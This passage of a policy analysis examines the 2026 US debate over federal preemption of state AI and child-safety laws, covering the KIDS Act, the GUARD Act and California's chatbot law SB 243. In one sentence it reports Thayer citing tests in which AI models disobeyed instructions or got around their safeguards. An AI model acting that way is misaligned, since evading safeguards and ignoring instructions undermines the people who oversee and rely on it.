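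Loesel, an analyst at the free-market James Madison Institute, urged the administration to refuse the exchange. He argued that the administration would be accepting age checks for every app store user and new pressure on platforms to remove lawful speech in return for a narrow and undefined limit on state law. Cantwell objected for the opposite reason, telling reporters that there was no need to tie children's safety "to bad AI policy".

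The House passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, without waiting for the deal. The bill had cleared committee in March 2026 by 28 votes to 24, with every Democrat voting against it. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* lists its preemption language among their objections. Republicans then made concessions on state law, according to Whitford's *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, 'knowledge'* (2026). On June 29 the House passed the revised bill 267 to 117 under a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, 11 votes more than it needed. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that the bill's negotiators expected White House support, possibly in exchange for later help with AI preemption.

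The clause that passed was far narrower than the moratorium. It preempts state laws only to the extent that they "conflict" with the act, and it expressly preserves state laws that give "greater protection to minors" and state contract, tort and product liability law. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) gives two examples. A state law that barred gaming platforms from limiting users' spending would probably be preempted, because the federal act requires such limits for minors. A state law that gave parents more control than the act requires might not be. The clause uses the language of conflict preemption but works mostly as a federal floor, which is how both the research service and Thayer describe it.

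Cantwell said the package's preemption language would have prevented landmark lawsuits against social media companies in California. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, replied that the language's explicit purpose was to let states pass and enforce stronger laws. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports both statements. The text supports Pallone, though a court could still find such lawsuits preempted. In *Geier*, the carmaker won even though the auto safety statute preserved liability under state common law. The KIDS Act's protection for stricter state laws would make such a ruling harder to reach.

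The Senate's main objection concerned the duty of care. Its version of the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in designing features that might harm minors. The House version would instead require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures." Blackburn insisted on the stronger duty, and her Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, wanted no preemption in the bill.

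### The position in December 2026

By the end of November, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not enacted before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

They will do so in a new Congress, after Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto what Democrats pass. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees divided government as an opening for light regulation that both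 sides could accept, but it could equally produce deadlock. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, has suggested that Democrats may hold out for stronger safeguards next year rather than accept the concessions they negotiated in the minority.

On November 19, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act with what she calls "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. The revision would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. She had not released the full text by November 29. The effect of floor preemption will depend largely on who decides whether a state law is "more protective", particularly if the law requires more audits than the federal act but less disclosure.

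A floor would give the technology industry much less than it wanted. CCIA estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also leaves out the cost of any harm that state laws would have prevented and federal rules would not.

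Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, put the case more modestly at a Broadband Breakfast panel in Washington on December 1. He said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim is a harmonized national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He cited laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He warned that small companies might leave states where compliance became too difficult.

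Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states to handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, two of the areas the FRONTIER Act would have reserved for Congress. He also criticized the proposed three-year preemption, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

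Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, accepted that a federal law could set a common standard if it was strong enough. He said Congress should match the best protections in state law, and that courts could then use ordinary conflict preemption to settle any direct clashes.

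## Thayer's terms for accepting preemption

Butler's terms resemble those that Thayer set out in an op-ed for The Daily Signal on July 16, 2026, seventeen days after the House passed the KIDS Act. Thayer wrote that the question was "not whether Congress should preempt state law, but to what extent". He described preemption as a bargain in which Congress may take more power from the states only if it gives the public stronger federal protection.

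### Three options and their price

A federal floor requires the least from Congress. Thayer put the KIDS Act in this category. He objected that a floor does little about the patchwork of state laws, which he believes "threatens to slow AI development".

Thayer preferred conflict preemption, which he called "the most promising path forward" and defined as displacing only state laws that "directly interfere with federal law". In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, with its duty of care, and the App Store Accountability Act. States could still fill "genuine gaps", and people could still sue companies if their claims were consistent with federal law. He believed Blackburn and the White House were negotiating such a deal. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reported that her office had ruled out "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety".

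Thayer was open to field preemption, which would largely end the patchwork of state AI laws, but only if Congress added the SCREEN Act and the GUARD Act to the other two bills. He called that "a tall order" and thought anything less would be hard to justify, because field preemption could end many of the lawsuits that states have brought against AI companies.

### The four bills

The SCREEN Act would make pornography websites verify their visitors' ages. The KIDS Act already contains parts of it, according to IAPP's *US House passes the KIDS Act*. The App Store Accountability Act would require app stores to check every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or installs a major update.

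The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would apply its duty of care to features such as endless scroll and to harms such as anxiety, depression and eating disorders. House negotiators dropped the duty after critics warned that it would lead to censorship.

Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act is the only one of the four bills written specifically for AI. The Washington Examiner's *False GUARD* (2026) explains that it would restrict minors' access to AI companions and require chatbots to verify ages. Thayer includes it for its private right of action against chatbot companies, but the version Hawley introduced in October 2025 left enforcement to federal and state attorneys general. Thayer may have meant a later version or been thinking of the AI LEAD Act, another Hawley bill, which would let injured people sue AI developers. Without a right to sue, the four bills would not replace the lawsuits that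 field preemption could end.

The four bills also deal almost entirely with children. If Congress occupied the whole field of AI regulation, it would remove state laws on biased hiring software, voice cloning and the catastrophic risks of advanced models, and the bills would not replace them. Thayer treats the bills as a minimum, and his own principle seems to require much more.

### A California chatbot law under each option

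California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. At least every three hours, operators must tell users they know to be minors to take a break and remind them that the chatbot is not human. Operators must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, report annually to the state's suicide prevention office. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) cites the law as an example of a private right of action.

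The chatbot rules that House Republicans put into their package in March were milder. According to Axios, they would require a provider to disclose that its chatbot is an AI system and to advise children to take a break after three hours of continuous chatting. They would also bar the provider from letting the chatbot pose as a doctor or other licensed professional.

Under a federal floor, all of SB 243 would survive.

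Nearly all of the state law would probably survive conflict preemption too. A single reminder every three hours could satisfy both laws, and the federal duties would not prevent a company from keeping a suicide protocol or filing a report. A company might argue that Congress wanted only public officials to enforce chatbot rules, but a court would look for some sign of that in the federal statute.

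Field preemption would displace the whole law, including the reminder that matches the federal one. Families could still sue for negligence if Congress preserved ordinary injury claims, but they would lose the specific right SB 243 gives them.

In this case, then, Thayer's preferred option would leave companies with about as much of a patchwork as the floor he criticizes.

### What conflict preemption adds to a floor

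Courts apply conflict preemption to every federal statute, whether or not Congress chooses it. A federal floor differs mainly in how it treats stricter state laws. A well-drafted floor expressly protects them, while conflict preemption alone leaves courts to decide whether those laws obstruct Congress's goals.

If a state required a break reminder every hour, for example, a company could obey both laws by sending one every hour. The outcome would depend on why Congress had chosen three hours, and two Supreme Court cases suggest opposite answers.

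In *Geier v. American Honda*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a lawsuit demanding an airbag would upset a deliberate federal plan. Regulators had chosen to phase in automatic restraints, starting with a tenth of each carmaker's 1987 models. If Congress had similarly chosen three hours to balance safety and convenience, the hourly rule might be preempted.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that federal law did not preempt a state lawsuit. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost part of an arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. A jury found the manufacturer's warning inadequate, and the company replied that the Food and Drug Administration had approved the label. The Court sided with Levine because the company could have strengthened the warning on its own and Congress had long treated state lawsuits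 as a complement to federal drug regulation. If three hours were likewise only a minimum, the hourly rule would stand.

Congress must therefore make uniformity part of the federal law's purpose for conflict preemption to bring the "substantially greater national uniformity" that Thayer expects. The more firmly Congress does so, the closer the result comes to field preemption on the law's subject. Thayer doesn't say how he would word such a provision.

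Legislators have tended to combine the two options. Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act relies on conflict preemption, but Hayden points out that the draft also lets states enact stronger protections for children and consumers. The KIDS Act combines the two as well. Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* reported that the act omits any general preemption of state AI laws, so it was never likely to do much about the patchwork that worries Thayer.

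*Wyeth* also undermines Thayer's example of pharmaceutical safety as a subject on which Congress has used field preemption, because Levine won under state law against the maker of a federally approved drug. The Court noted that Congress had written an express preemption clause for medical devices but not for prescription drugs. Thayer's other example, airline safety, is stronger, since several federal appeals courts have held that federal law occupies at least part of that field. The history of drug regulation does support his caution about field preemption, because it shows that close federal supervision can coexist with lawsuits under state law.

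### States acting until Congress does

Thayer supports state regulation for practical reasons. He describes the states' lawsuits and child-safety bills as a response to parents who feel overwhelmed, and he would let Congress displace much of this work once it offered something better. Heritage's Cochrane similarly wrote in June 2025 that states must remain free to act "absent a comprehensive federal AI framework".

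During the moratorium fight, Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in the Washington Examiner that nothing in the Constitution lets Congress prohibit all state regulation of a new technology. His article, *Federalism doesn't end with artificial intelligence*, relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. He wanted states to coordinate voluntarily, as they have done with the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business transactions.

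Haskins conceded that Congress may regulate interstate commerce, which includes most AI products because companies sell them nationwide. His objection is stronger against a moratorium with no federal rules attached, since Congress may not order states to stop legislating. Thayer's bargain largely avoids this problem because it would place federal duties on private companies. But a federal law strong enough to satisfy Thayer would not satisfy someone who thinks that states should lead on principle.

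Thayer's July 2025 privacy testimony was similarly practical. He tied the reach of preemption to the scope of federal law, as he did again in 2026, but he was explaining why a comprehensive law needs preemption rather than setting conditions for accepting it, as he did in 2026.

His view of private lawsuits changed more. In 2025 he doubted their value and praised enforcement by state attorneys general, but in 2026 he made a private right of action a condition of field preemption. The different subjects may explain some of the change, since a family whose child has died has more at stake than a typical member of a privacy class action.

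He also gave more weight to competition with China. In June 2025 he had dismissed technology companies' claim that they needed free use of data to keep America ahead. By July 2026 he was calling the AI race a priority alongside child safety and accepting that state laws might slow American developers. He had not endorsed the companies' copyright argument, so his emphasis changed more than his position.

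### The argument against leaving AI to the market

In *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026), a Washington Examiner essay published two months before the op-ed, Thayer explained why he wanted AI rules at all. He wrote it for a series of debates among conservative think tanks and aimed it at libertarians who oppose even targeted regulation.

Thayer argued that companies seeking profit won't reliably protect competition, privacy or civil liberties, especially when a few of them control the best models, the largest datasets and the computing power needed to compete. He compared AI with social media, where he believes regulators waited until the dominant companies were almost impossible to dislodge. He also cited tests in which AI models disobeyed instructions or got around their safeguards. He called for "clear rules around transparency, accountability, and fair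 access", but didn't say whether Congress or the states should write them.

Thayer overstates some of his evidence. He writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that AI "destroys humanity". At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction. Thayer also quotes Amodei as worrying that Anthropic had developed technology that could create the worst national security threat in a century. Amodei used those words in an essay to imagine how an official might describe much more powerful future systems.

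Thayer's claim that 42% of children use chatbots for companionship also looks too high. A month earlier, *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026) cited a survey in which 64% used chatbots for any purpose. Together, the figures would mean that about two-thirds of young users treat chatbots as companions. A 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology did find 42%, but that was the share of high school students who said that they or someone they knew had used AI in this way.

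These errors affect how urgent the danger appears more than whether AI needs rules. The comparison with social media doesn't rely on them, but it is also uncertain. Early regulation can protect large companies from new competitors, as Thayer had warned senators.

### Other conservatives on the bargain

Thayer's colleagues at the America First Policy Institute sort state laws by what the laws require. In *An America First Federal AI Framework*, published six days after Trump signed his executive order, Mahmood and Burtell (2025) praised the order but asked agencies to act against only "the most egregious state excesses". They wanted to preserve transparency and child-safety laws like those of Utah and Arkansas. Their main target was Colorado's AI Act, which imposes a duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. They accused the Act of forcing progressive ideology into AI systems, which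 is a strained description of that duty.

Thayer's test depends more than Mahmood and Burtell's on what Congress offers in exchange for preemption. He could accept preemption of a good Utah law if federal protections were strong enough, whereas they would use the law as a basis for the federal standard. Their proposed standard also covers more than his four bills. It would require developers to publicly disclose the value judgments built into their models, significant security incidents, and tests of capabilities that might threaten national security.

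Wesley Hodges, acting director of Heritage's Tech Policy Center, objected to a different kind of exchange. Some supporters of preemption say that states can manage with "tech neutral" laws, such as general bans on fraud and negligence. In *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook*, Hodges (2025) compared this to abolishing speed limits because reckless drivers can still be sued. He argued that general laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and that "if you want seatbelts, you must require seatbelts." He supported national standards only if they were real.

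Hodges underrates how much the threat of a lawsuit can make companies careful in advance. But a general negligence law doesn't specify when a chatbot company must check a user's age. In his April paper, Thayer recommended specific rules that would require chatbot companies to make users open accounts, to verify their ages, to link children's accounts to a parent's, and to publish assessments of the risks to children.

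The Institute for Family Studies questions whether the patchwork of state AI laws is serious enough to justify much preemption. Hayden examined 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, regulated those who develop or use AI. Many of the rest funded research or education. He concluded that the states were moving toward a consensus that Congress could copy, and he accepted that narrow preemption might be useful.

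Hayden's count is a better guide than the number of bills, which Thayer uses when he cites hundreds of child-safety proposals in 27 states. But one demanding law in a large state can affect developers everywhere, as Thierer had argued. Hayden's count also stops before a busy year. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 14 states under one-party control, eight Republican and six Democratic, passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026. That supports Hayden's claim of a consensus, but companies also have more state laws to compare and follow.

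Loesel, who urged the White House to refuse Blackburn's deal, objects to the bills themselves. He points out that the App Store Accountability Act treats gambling apps, weather apps and the Bible alike, so adults would have to prove their age to reach any of them. He expects the GUARD Act to require government ID or banking data from people who use companion chatbots. He fears the FTC could use the Kids Online Safety Act to press platforms to suppress speech the government dislikes. He wants Congress to consider each bill on its own merits and notes that parents can already use controls from Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

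Thayer has not answered Loesel directly, but he anticipated parts of this objection in his April paper. He relied on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography websites. Thayer reads the decision as letting governments check ages online wherever they may do so offline, as with alcohol or tattoos. He also argued that the right to anonymity mainly protects people from retaliation or ostracism by others, a danger he considers small or absent "when your only interaction is with a robot".

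The second argument is unconvincing because people tell chatbots about their health, politics and relationships, and a company can keep those records or hand them to the government. His reading of *Paxton* is plausible but goes well beyond the case, which concerned sexual material that minors have no constitutional right to see. Thayer acknowledged that many commentators read the decision more narrowly and that several pending appeals could change the law.

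The paper is less helpful on the Kids Online Safety Act. Thayer advised legislators to avoid restrictions based on content, and the bill's supporters say it regulates only design. But a platform worried about liability for eating disorders might well start by removing posts about dieting, the kind of suppression Loesel predicts.
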